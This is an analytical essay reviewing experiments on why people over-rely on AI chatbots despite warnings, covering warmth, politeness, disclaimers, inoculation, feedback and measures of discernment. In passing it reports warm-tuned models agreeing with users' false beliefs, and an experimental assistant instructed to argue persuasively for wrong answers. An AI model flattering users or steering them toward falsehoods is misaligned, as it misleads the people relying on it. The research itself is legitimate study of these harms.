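When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one (p = 0.030). Warmth roughly doubled the estimated odds of agreeing, which would raise a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer to about 67%. Yet warmth had no significant effect on how many of these questions people got right. Both results can be true because each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

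Yazan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that warmth increases over-reliance. But their estimate for right answers is almost as large, and only just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that people were more inclined to agree with a friendly chatbot whether it was right or wrong. That would mean they relied on it more, with no sign that they became worse at telling true answers from false ones.

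Other studies find that a likable manner raises trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people put more trust in a more conversational chatbot, even when it was badly wrong. *Can you imagine?* (Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg, 2025) found that fabrications hurt customers' satisfaction less when a company's chatbot seemed more human, and it recommends that companies make their chatbots human-like. A company that followed this advice might get fewer complaints about false answers even if its chatbot gave just as many.

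Warmth can also change the answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals. The warm versions were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026). They also made 10% to 30% more mistakes on topics such as medical advice, the Oxford Internet Institute reports. Yazan's experiment held the facts constant, so it can't show how warmth changes the answers. Users of a friendly product may be more willing to agree with answers that are also less accurate.

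Politeness had a different effect in the experiment by Pak and colleagues. They gave 196 students a quiz of 30 difficult questions, and 120 of the students had help from a simulated chatbot. The chatbot answered 21 questions correctly and nine falsely. For example, it might say that Giancarlo Fabbroni, an invented Italian immigrant, designed Hearst Castle, when the architect was Julia Morgan. Some students saw neutral answers, and others saw versions with polite phrases such as "with respect".

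The researchers expected politeness to make students more cautious about all the answers. It did, but the students also unexpectedly got better at telling right answers from false ones. The researchers call this improvement modest. Sensitivity, their measure of this ability, rose from 0.79 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper reports that students followed false answers 25% of the time with the neutral chatbot and 20% with the polite one.

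Those percentages appear to be shares of all thirty questions, not of the nine with false answers. Students with the polite chatbot scored 69% on the quiz. Suppose they had really followed 62% of the 21 right answers, as the paper also reports, and 20% of the nine false ones. Their highest possible score would then have been (0.62 × 21 + 0.80 × 9) / 30, or about 67%. If the percentages are shares of all thirty questions, the numbers fit, and they give this picture:

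| Measure | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 21 | 19.2 | 18.6 |
| False answers followed, out of 9 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Quiz score | 68% | 69% |
| Average trust rating | 6.03 | 5.69 |
| Average rating of mental effort | 3.75 | 4.71 |

On this reading, politeness helped more than the paper suggests. Recalculated from the group averages, sensitivity would rise from about 0.64 to about 0.73. The students were also much easier to mislead than the published rates imply. Those with the neutral chatbot followed about five of every six false answers, even though they had to rate each answer's quality before using it and found out after every question whether they had been right.

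Trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, so a survey of attitudes would have missed the effect. Pak and colleagues suggest that students paid more attention to the polite answers, possibly because they were unusual. That would explain the higher ratings of mental effort. The rewriting may also have changed more than the tone. The polite version of the Fabbroni answer ended by saying that his forgotten role "warrants polite further inquiry", which comes close to telling the reader to check.

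The results on warmth and politeness therefore don't contradict each other. "Amazing question!" flatters the user, while "with respect" is formal and a little odd in an encyclopedia-style answer. A company trying to reduce over-reliance would have no good reason to expect a cheerful assistant to have the effect Pak and colleagues found.

### Disclaimers that make a company look honest

A notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" could also raise trust, if some people give the company credit for admitting its product's faults. This idea comes from persuasion research. According to a study that Blanchard and colleagues cite, thinking about a seller's tactics can make the seller more credible when the tactics themselves seem credible.

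Experiments with AI-written text give this explanation mixed support. In *Always Check Important Information!*, a disclaimer about AI's limitations raised credibility ratings, as the explanation predicts. But a disclaimer that described AI's strengths and admitted no weaknesses raised them too. Perhaps any detailed note makes a text look carefully produced. Yan and Tan similarly guess that a prominent label makes a system look professional. Other admissions of fallibility have had the opposite effect. People became less willing to use Kim's fictional assistant when it expressed doubt in the first person, and Zhou's risk cards lowered trust.

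None of these experiments asked people how they interpreted the disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues note that whether users see disclaimers as credible or manipulative "remains unstudied".

### Invented reasons that become one's own

A warning is also of little use once people forget where a claim came from. *When Hallucinations Travel* describes two preregistered studies of how this can happen, with 295 and 242 participants. Participants read standardized information about medications, received an AI reply containing false claims of varying severity, and then chose a medication.

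In the first study, more severe fabrications changed how people understood one of the risks and how much weight they gave to a drug's speed and duration. People also became more confused about whether a claim had come from the AI or from the original information, especially when the AI had invented an explanation for why something happens.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the AI's reply says one drug is gentler on the stomach because the body absorbs it through the mouth. Unlike a bare statistic, that sentence gives the reader a reason she can use to justify a choice. She may then say she prefers the drug because it bypasses the stomach, and later not remember whether she read this in the official information or in the AI's reply. Blanchard and colleagues similarly argue that explanations in general can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

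The second study recorded people as they talked through their decisions. When the fabrications were more severe, people used more of the AI's false content in their reasoning, relied less on the original evidence and evaluated the claims less critically. They also reasoned less about where their information had come from when they recalled the exchange. The effects were more limited when people passed information on or looked back on their choice, so the risk seems greatest when a person is putting together reasons for a decision.

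In a study covered by PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, people who talked to misleading chatbots formed the most false memories. Talking to the AI also made people less confident about accurate details. The study tested memory right after the conversation, so it doesn't show how long the false memories lasted.

Neither of the medication studies tested a warning, but their results suggest a limit on what a warning can do. Within a single session, people lost track of where a claim had come from, and remembering that ChatGPT makes mistakes doesn't help someone who has forgotten that the claim came from ChatGPT. The source was similarly lost when West Midlands Police copied Copilot's sentence into a report that carried no notice.

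### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

The explanations so far treat reading past a warning as a lapse. It can also be a sensible decision, because checking takes effort and most answers are right. A person gains from checking an answer when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of the check. The left side is the loss that a check can be expected to prevent.

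Illingworth says it takes him about two minutes to ask for the original source of a claim. As an illustration, suppose a reader values her time at $45 an hour, so those two minutes cost her $1.50. Suppose also that a wrong answer would cost her $50 and that a check would catch 80% of errors. If the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, checking saves her an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × $50 = $2.00, which is more than the check costs. If the chance is 1%, checking saves only $0.40, and she is better off accepting the answer. Checking breaks even at an error chance of $1.50 / (0.8 × $50), or 3.75%.

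"ChatGPT can make mistakes" is equally true in both cases, so she can't use it to tell which one she is in. Suppose she asks a hundred questions, of which 95 have a 1% chance of a wrong answer and five have a 40% chance. The average is just under 3%, below the break-even point. If she knows only the average, her best policy is to check nothing, and she can expect to lose nearly $150. To do better, she would need to know which five answers were risky, and the notice doesn't contain that information. She could then check those five for $7.50 and expect to avoid $80 of the loss.

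Checking everything an assistant says is hardly practical. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking, so someone who followed the usual warning literally would lose much of the time the assistant had saved her. Accepting an answer takes almost no effort. In a study of realistic tasks that Blanchard and colleagues review, the people who relied most on a faulty assistant often copied whole paragraphs.

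A student in Pak's quiz who accepted every answer from the chatbot, including all nine false ones, would have scored 70%, compared with 39% for students without a chatbot. That is also slightly more than the average in either group that used it. Models have improved since then, so wrong answers are less likely. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier models had answered badly, but current models answered most of them correctly, so they had to write five of their six questions themselves.

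The chance that a check succeeds, d, may be lower than people assume. When the chatbot in Yazan's experiment was wrong, people who opened more web pages were not significantly more likely to find the right answer. The experiment used questions on which online sources conflict, so ordinary questions should be easier to check. But Aslett and colleagues found across five experiments on news that searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. If d in the example fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the break-even error chance would rise from 3.75% to 10%.

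However, people don't seem to make this calculation for each answer. In Yazan's experiment, 82 of the 199 participants visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot was right made no significant difference to whether participants asked it a follow-up question or consulted another AI tool. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Checking appears to be mostly a personal habit, although the questions were similar and the stakes stayed the same, so participants had little reason to vary how much they checked.

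The bonus was too small to explain why so many people checked. It was ten pence for a correct answer, less than participants earned in half a minute at about £12.50 an hour. Because the chatbot was wrong half the time, even a perfect check would have gained them only five pence on average. Some probably checked because they were curious or wanted to do the task properly. Others may have thought the questions were too hard for a chatbot. People who thought so agreed with it less, which helped them when it was wrong and hurt them when it was right.

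People who said they knew more about a topic did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, apparently because they agreed with it more. If they were less inclined to doubt answers on familiar topics, then they misjudged how likely an answer was to be wrong on the very topics they felt most able to judge. By contrast, participants who knew more about chatbots got more questions right when the chatbot was wrong, and did not do significantly worse when it was right.

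The calculation also includes only the loss to the person who decides whether to check. Whoever ran the Copilot search for West Midlands Police saved a few minutes by not looking up the West Ham match, and the false sentence could have helped keep Maccabi's supporters out of the stadium. A fair calculation would include the supporters' loss in L, but an officer in a hurry has little reason to include it.

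Courts have in effect decided who bears some of these losses. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Judges in several countries have also penalized lawyers for filing citations that an AI had invented, holding the lawyers responsible for failing to check them. For a lawyer facing such a penalty, L is far more than $50, so looking up a citation is worthwhile even when an error is very unlikely.

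## The view that people must see fabrications before they rely less

Supporters of this view think people rely less on an assistant once they have seen it get something wrong, and that a warning can't replace that experience. For example, a lawyer who has paid a penalty for filing an invented citation will probably look up the next citation.

"Seeing" a fabrication can mean reading an explanation of how AI misleads people, looking at an example, or acting on a false answer and then discovering that it was false. The tenant who asked about her notice period might read a leaflet about invented legal rules, or see a screenshot of an assistant giving someone else the wrong period. Or she might start paying the higher rent after two weeks, then hear from a neighbor that the law gave her two months.

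She would learn from the neighbor, as she couldn't from a notice, that the false answer had looked just like the true ones she had accepted before, and that her own sense of what sounds reasonable had failed to catch it. She would also know what kind of question the assistant got wrong and how the mistake harmed her.

The difficulty is that somebody has to tell the user the answer was wrong. If nobody does, she will remember it as one of the times the assistant helped.

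### Explaining in advance how AI misleads

*Inoculation* means explaining or demonstrating in advance how a source misleads, so that people resist it later. Spearing, Gile and colleagues tested an inoculation against AI in two experiments with 1,223 US adults, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025). Most participants read an article in favor of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote a one-sided article for the first experiment. For the second, it supplied invented evidence, such as a "Professor Michael Roberts" whose research supposedly showed a 30% increase in innovation and patent filings.

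The inoculation was a passage, read before the article, explaining that AI systems pick up human biases from their training data and sometimes produce false claims. The second experiment used a longer version, which described how AI tools invent statistics, quotes and studies and attach them to real or fake experts. Other groups saw ChatGPT's usual notice after the article, or a short *debunking*, which listed criticisms of trickle-down economics and said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading. One group in the first experiment read a passage praising AI instead.

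Participants then rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics and eight about their trust in AI-generated content. The table gives the results in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics assuming equal group sizes. The last column shows how much more each group agreed with the article's position than people who had read a neutral text.

| Experiment | What people saw | Trust in AI, compared with the article alone | Influence of the article |
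|---|---|---|---|
| First | Article alone | – | 0.64 |
| First | Article under a human author's name | lower | 0.45 |
| First | Praise of AI, then article | no significant difference | 0.6 or 0.7 |
| First | Inoculation, then article | 0.43 lower | 0.57 |
| First | Article, then ChatGPT's notice | no significant difference | 0.58 |
| Second | Article alone | – | 0.85 |
| Second | Article under a human author's name | no significant difference | 0.66 |
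| Second | Inoculation, then article | 0.38 lower | 0.60 |
| Second | Article, then debunking | no significant difference | 0.48 |
| Second | Inoculation, article, then debunking | 0.72 lower | 0.20 |

(The test statistics for the group that read praise of AI give the size of a small difference but not its direction, hence the two values.)

The inoculation lowered trust in both experiments but did not significantly reduce the article's influence in either. In the first, trust fell by 0.43 standard deviations, while the article's influence fell by only 0.07. Measuring only trust would have made the inoculation look successful. Part of the drop in trust may also have occurred because people rated AI a few minutes after reading a passage about its faults.

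ChatGPT's notice did no better. In a Bayesian analysis, the results were nearly six times as likely if the notice had no effect on the article's influence as if it had one. This is firmer evidence against general warnings than the trial with medical students provided, and the content really was misleading. But participants read an article, as they might on a news site, rather than asking an assistant for help.

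Debunking worked better than the notice, but besides exposing false evidence, it gave readers arguments against trickle-down economics, which may have changed some opinions by themselves. Spearing and colleagues conclude that inoculation and debunking together eliminated the article's influence. Readers who received both did not differ significantly from people who had never read the article, but the estimate of 0.20 is still about a quarter of the original influence, so it would be safer to say that the influence was greatly reduced.

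Spearing and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why people trusted AI less but still agreed with the article. Participants may not have known enough economics to find the flaws, or they may have expected to notice any misinformation and so thought the passage was meant for somebody else. However, readers were about as persuaded by the human author, "Alex Kennedy", about whom they knew nothing, as by ChatGPT. A simpler possibility is that they judged the arguments and paid little attention to who had made them, in which case discrediting the author would not change much.

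Discrediting a source can reduce people's reliance on it in other settings. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) had people read false information about fictional events, then attacked the source's credibility. People relied less on what the source had said when they were told it had a conflict of interest or a poor record. A record of particular errors by one source is closer to what supporters of this view have in mind than a passage about AI in general.

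### Adding an activity

Spearing and colleagues proposed that inoculation might work better if people directly experienced an AI making mistakes. *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* came closer to testing this, with 400 participants. The misleading article, again written by AI, was about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. One group first read an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead, and a second read the explanation and completed an educational activity. A third group read the misleading article with no preparation, and a fourth read a neutral one.

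Both forms of inoculation lowered trust in AI-generated information, and this time also reduced the article's influence on people's beliefs. The version with the activity had larger effects, but neither version removed the article's influence entirely.

A written explanation reduced the influence of an article about sunscreen, but it did not have a statistically significant effect on the influence of an article about tax cuts. The difference may be due to chance. If the true effect is 0.25 standard deviations, as estimated in Spearing's second experiment, an experiment with 100 people in each group has only a little over a 40% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Three experiments have tested a written explanation and one produced a significant result, which is about what one would expect.

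The topic may matter too. Many Americans have political loyalties that incline them for or against tax cuts, but few people have a settled opinion about nanoparticles, so doubt about the source may count for more with nanoparticles. Spearing's explanation fits less well, because if people need to know a subject before an inoculation can help them, it should have failed for nanoparticles, which most people presumably know even less about than tax.

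The wording could also explain part of the difference. Spearing's second passage described invented experts and statistics, and the article that followed contained both. That passage had a larger estimated effect than the first, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that its closer match to the article was the reason.

The benefit of the activity supports this view only weakly. People who complete an activity spend longer thinking about how AI misleads, and the extra time might help whatever the activity involves. Finding out that an answer you trusted was false also differs from doing an educational exercise.

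Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* summarizes a wider set of studies in which brief explanations of how AI generates content, reminders that it makes errors, and prompts to think about accuracy lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. According to the playbook, the effect across hundreds of millions of users is likely to be substantial. That may be too hopeful, because in Spearing's experiments people's opinion of the source changed much more than their opinion of the subject. These measures may also make people doubt true content.

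### Doctors with twenty hours of training

People may just need much more instruction than a two-minute leaflet provides. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants were doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

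The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical resources. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know each participant's group scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

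| Measure | Sound advice | Flawed advice in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Both differences were statistically significant. They are averages over all six cases, so the harm in the three cases with errors must have been greater. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the second group must have named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the other cases, compared with about 90% in the first group.

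The trial shows that doctors can complete a long course and still follow bad advice. The course may still have helped, because every participant had taken it and the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, who might have done worse. The 62% also means the doctors got most of the flawed cases right. Some may not have looked at the flawed advice, since only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

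Supporters of this view could say that the course mostly told doctors about errors, and that doctors needed to be fooled by one and then find out. Some medical teachers now combine instruction with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then did an exercise using a chatbot for diagnostic reasoning.

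### What people report after meeting a fabrication

Many users have already come across fabrications by accident. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, how this had affected them. Of those who used language models, 49% said their trust was unchanged, 20% reported a slight drop and 31% a significant one.

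Some people in the last group seem to have lost their trust during the survey, which included an example of a fabrication. One, who had not known that models fabricate, wrote that the example made them doubt every answer AI had ever given them. Another, who had been using ChatGPT to summarize many texts, wondered whether to stop using it. These reactions are the best evidence in the study that an example can affect people who have overlooked a notice for months. But the survey ended there, so nobody knows whether either person used ChatGPT differently afterward.

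The 49% figure is hard to interpret because it may include people who noticed errors but dismissed them, people who were already skeptical and had little trust to lose, and people who had never noticed a fabrication. About a third of users said they had not encountered one or weren't sure. Someone who had accepted twenty false answers without noticing would truthfully report that fabrications had not affected her trust.

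People's reports of their own behavior are also unreliable. In the same survey, 38% said they always verify a model's output and 51% said they do so selectively. Ryser and colleagues cite an international survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. The results may differ partly because the surveys had different respondents, but some participants contradicted themselves, saying that they verified everything and also that they accepted the model's summaries as they were. Others said their attitude had changed but their use had not. One said the errors had made them "a bit suspicious", but they used ChatGPT as much as before.

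Ryser and colleagues conclude that people who meet fabrications adjust their trust to the situation instead of losing trust in every situation. Their participants described doing this. One trusted an answer completely if it was "ok to be wrong" and 70% to 80% if it had to be correct. That is a sensible way to decide when to check, but an answer isn't more likely to be false just because it matters more. The study also didn't compare people's trust with whether the answers were right.

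*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologize, found a similar mix of reactions. After a fabrication, about 20% of responses said further trust would depend on how the AI performed, 18% expressed distrust and 15% mentioned using AI differently. These responses are also statements of what people intend to do.

### Finding out that the assistant was wrong

In the most direct tests, people can follow an assistant's answer, learn whether it was right, and then decide whether to follow the assistant again. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, report four such experiments. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and answered those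 again.

The researchers assigned the assistant an answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers recorded how often people gave up their own answer for the assistant's.

Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant was unsure about, and the assistant was right about half the time. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong.

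| First four conversations | Switched on a question they were unsure of | Switched on a question they were sure of and had right |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, participants saw the correct answers | 95% | 67% |
| Assistant right, participants did not see them | 90% | 38% |
| Assistant wrong, participants saw the correct answers | 61% | 21% |
| Assistant wrong, participants did not see them | 89% | 48% |

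The last two rows are the best evidence for this view. After seeing that the assistant was wrong four times, 21% of people let it talk them out of a correct answer they were sure of. Among people who heard the same kind of false arguments but never saw the correct answers, 48% did. The third experiment assigned people to these conditions at random, so differences between participants are unlikely to explain the gap. In the first two experiments, which the researchers ran separately, the corresponding figures were 61% and 89%.

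The instructions also warned every participant that "The advisor may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. The experiments had no group without the warning, so they can't show whether it had any effect. Even with the warning, 89% of unsure participants switched to the answer of an assistant that had just been wrong four times.

People who didn't see the correct answers still rejected many of the assistant's false claims. In the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them during the first four conversations, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. Yet in the last conversation they followed an assistant with a bad record at least as often as one with a good record. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, people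 learn much less from a fabrication they only suspect than from one they have confirmed.

People also sometimes relied on the assistant despite saying they distrusted it. In the first experiment, participants who knew the assistant had been wrong every time rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them then followed it on the last question. They were unsure of their own answers, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of participants across the experiment would have switched by chance. Even so, people who have been misled four times and say they distrust an assistant may still follow it when they have no better idea.

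### When experience teaches people to rely more

The first row of the table fits this view less well. Participants who had learned from feedback that the assistant was right four times were the easiest to mislead on the fifth question, and 67% of them gave up a correct answer they had been sure of.

Everyday users are much more likely to see four right answers in a row than four errors. An assistant that is right nine times in ten will give four right answers in a row about two thirds of the time. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust fell after the AI's advice had made someone's prediction worse, but that feedback increased trust over the whole session because people saw that the AI was usually accurate.

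The quiz by Pak and colleagues shows that people can learn little from seeing a chatbot's errors when these are mixed with correct answers. Students had feedback after every question, yet they still seem to have followed most of the chatbot's false answers. They may have correctly learned that the chatbot was usually right, but they couldn't tell from its past errors which answer would be wrong next.

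A worse record has a clearer effect. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, all participants saw the correct answers. Those whose assistant had been right in only half of the first four conversations switched to its answer in the last one 55% of the time, compared with 90% when the assistant had been right every time. When other people played the advisor, the figures were 45% and 51%, a difference that was not statistically significant. From the first conversation, before either had a record, participants followed the AI more than they followed human advisors. This suggests that users start with a lot of trust in a new assistant, rather than building it up slowly, and lose some when they learn of errors.

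These experiments exaggerate what users encounter in practice. The assistant had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, and it argued for false answers that it could have corrected. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and in the first experiment the average conversation lasted just over a minute. Feedback is also much poorer outside the experiments. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask assistants about things they don't know, and that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may come late, have several causes, or never become clear.

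### How long the effect lasts

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, gave people 60 questions to see how trust changes after errors. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. For each question, participants saw a simulated AI's answer and how confident it was, decided whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their decision, and then learned the result.

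The AI normally showed higher confidence when it was right. After ten questions, some participants saw a run of wrong answers given with high confidence, and then the AI returned to its normal pattern. The table shows how participants bet afterward, by the number of these errors they had seen.

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Decisions right, up to question 40 | Decisions right, after question 40 |
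|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

The drop in bets after a single error was small and not statistically significant. After five errors, people bet over a cent less than those who had seen none, and their bets had not recovered by the end. Decisions recovered better than bets did. People who had seen nine errors were right 72% of the time at first and 84% later, so they were learning to use the AI's confidence again while still betting cautiously.

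That caution reduced their earnings. From the nineteenth question on, people who had seen no confident errors earned an average of 207 cents, those who had seen five earned 158, and those who had seen nine earned 118. The AI was as reliable as before, so a bad experience with it had made people worse at using its good answers.

This recovery was slow only relative to the length of the experiment, which took less than seven minutes on average. The experiments by Peters and Scharlau also suggest that a lasting drop in trust doesn't guarantee a lasting change in how people use an AI.

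Research on robots suggests that trust can return even when it shouldn't. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people's ratings of a robot that helps with bathing fell when it first made errors, then rose almost to their starting level even though it kept making mistakes. The researchers could not say why, but people may have thought the errors were minor. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of participants were willing to let a robot try again after one failure and 63% after two. These results may not apply to AI assistants, because people can see a robot drop something but may never discover that an answer was fabricated.

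How a machine responds to its error also matters. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compared 19 people who heard a robot explain itself after breaking their trust with 19 who did not. By the end, average trust was 7.89 with the explanation, close to its level before the incident, and 6.21 without it. Assistants often apologize and explain themselves when a user points out a mistake. If users respond as they did to the robot, a smooth apology could undo much of what they had just learned, even though the next answer is no more likely to be true. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) studied chatbots that correct their own errors, but it examined only one correction in one session. It notes that nobody knows whether such corrections still preserve credibility after repeated mistakes.

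Few experiments show users an assistant's error and then measure how much they rely on it afterward. Those by Jones, Dhuliawala and their colleagues ended within one session, so they can't show whether someone who has been misled still checks answers days later. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* describes a longer test outside AI, in which researchers showed 375,597 Instagram users in Britain a 19-second video about emotionally manipulative content. In a quiz that 806 users answered, those who had seen the video were 21 percentage points better at identifying manipulation in a headline, and the effect persisted for five months. But readers can see emotional manipulation in a headline's wording, whereas the tenant's "two weeks" looked like any other answer, so a lesson in spotting suspicious wording would not have helped her.

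## Whether doubt falls on false answers or on all answers

Suppose the tenant's assistant had been right. It tells her that the law gives her two months' notice of a rent increase, but her landlord says two weeks. A warning under the input box that the assistant can make mistakes lowers her trust in it, so she believes the landlord and starts paying the higher rent about six weeks early.

Lower trust helps people only when the assistant is wrong. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people with more trust in chatbots answered more questions correctly when the chatbot was right and fewer when it was wrong. A fall in general trust, such as the one Spearing's inoculation produced, therefore can't show whether people are better off. That depends on which answers they stop following and how often the assistant is right.

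### Measuring discernment

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, set out three measures that treat reliance on good advice separately from reliance on bad advice. People answer a question, see an AI's advice, and answer again. The measures cover only cases where the first answer differed from the advice, because people who already agree with the advice don't have to choose between it and their own answer.

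rate of following good advice = good advice followed / all good advice

rate of rejecting bad advice = bad advice rejected / all bad advice

ratio = rate of following good advice / rate of following bad advice

Advice is good if it would improve on the person's first answer. The rate of following bad advice is 1 minus the rate of rejecting it. A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often.

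These figures are invented for illustration. Without a warning, people follow 80% of an assistant's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. With a warning, they follow 60% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones. Over-reliance falls by a quarter, but so does reliance on correct answers. The ratio between the two rates is 1.33 with or without the warning, so discernment has not improved.

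If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, the warning leads people to follow 15 fewer wrong answers but give up 180 correct ones. It would be worthwhile only if following a wrong answer did at least twelve times as much harm as giving up a correct one. That could be true for questions about drug doses, but it is unlikely for most questions people ask.

The balance gets worse as assistants improve. The next table applies the same invented rates to assistants of different accuracy.

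| Correct answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers no longer followed | Correct answers given up | Correct answers given up per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 75 | 100 | 1.3 |
| 800 | 30 | 160 | 5.3 |
| 900 | 15 | 180 | 12 |
| 980 | 3 | 196 | 65 |

Many of the experiments on warnings used an assistant that was wrong half the time, so doubting every answer did little harm. The same doubt would do much more harm with an assistant that is right 98% of the time. The table assumes that a person who rejects a correct answer never finds it elsewhere, though she may, and would then lose only the time spent looking.

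It also assumes that people remain equally suspicious as assistants improve. They would probably relax somewhat, but perhaps not enough. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) describes a long line of research on people looking for faults, targets or signs of disease. They often adjusted their threshold for reporting them too little to how common these were, a pattern known as "sluggish beta". Someone who learned to doubt chatbots in 2023 may therefore still doubt them too much now, and someone used to a reliable one may be slow to react if it gets worse.

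Bo's ratio also has a weakness, because it can rise when people simply become more suspicious of all answers. If the warning in the example had cut both rates by 20 percentage points, to 60% and 40%, the ratio would have risen from 1.33 to 1.5, even though the gap between the rates would still be 20 points.

Other researchers use signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general readiness to accept advice. It measures the ability as

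d′ = z(share of good advice followed) − z(share of bad advice followed)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell them apart. In the main example, d′ falls from 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 to 0.25 − (−0.13) = 0.38, so by this measure the warning made discernment worse. With the equal cut of 20 points, d′ falls to 0.51 while the ratio rises. It is safest to look at the two rates themselves before trusting any single number that combines them.

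### People who already reject too much

Whether more doubt would help also depends on how much people already doubt. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets containing over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and judging whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people's first judgment differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where the AI was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

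These people could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they followed 34% of the good advice and 20% of the bad. Their main problem was that they rejected too much advice overall. The published figures imply that when they and the AI disagreed, the AI was right about 62% of the time and they ended up right about 52% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. A warning that made them still more cautious would probably have made them less accurate. Berger and colleagues show with a mathematical model that when an AI is more accurate than its users, accepting more of its advice generally improves their accuracy, even if they can't tell very well when it is wrong.

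Most of these systems were classifiers that gave a verdict or a probability, and people may resist a bare verdict more than a fluent explanation. But students can also ignore a chatbot's good advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyzed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for a quiz. In 46 of them, the student ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, and in 13, the student followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer. Under-reliance was therefore a common way to lose marks, though students weren't necessarily more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, because ChatGPT may have given much more good advice.

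### A disclaimer that helped on one task

Bo and colleagues used their measures to compare three ways of reducing over-reliance. Each of their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas were in one jar (403) and how many jellybeans were in another (856).

After each first answer, participants saw advice from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. The researchers had prepared correct and incorrect advice for the logic questions and showed each about half the time. For the jars, they used five levels of advice, from far too low to far too high. Participants earned a small bonus for accurate answers, both before and after the advice.

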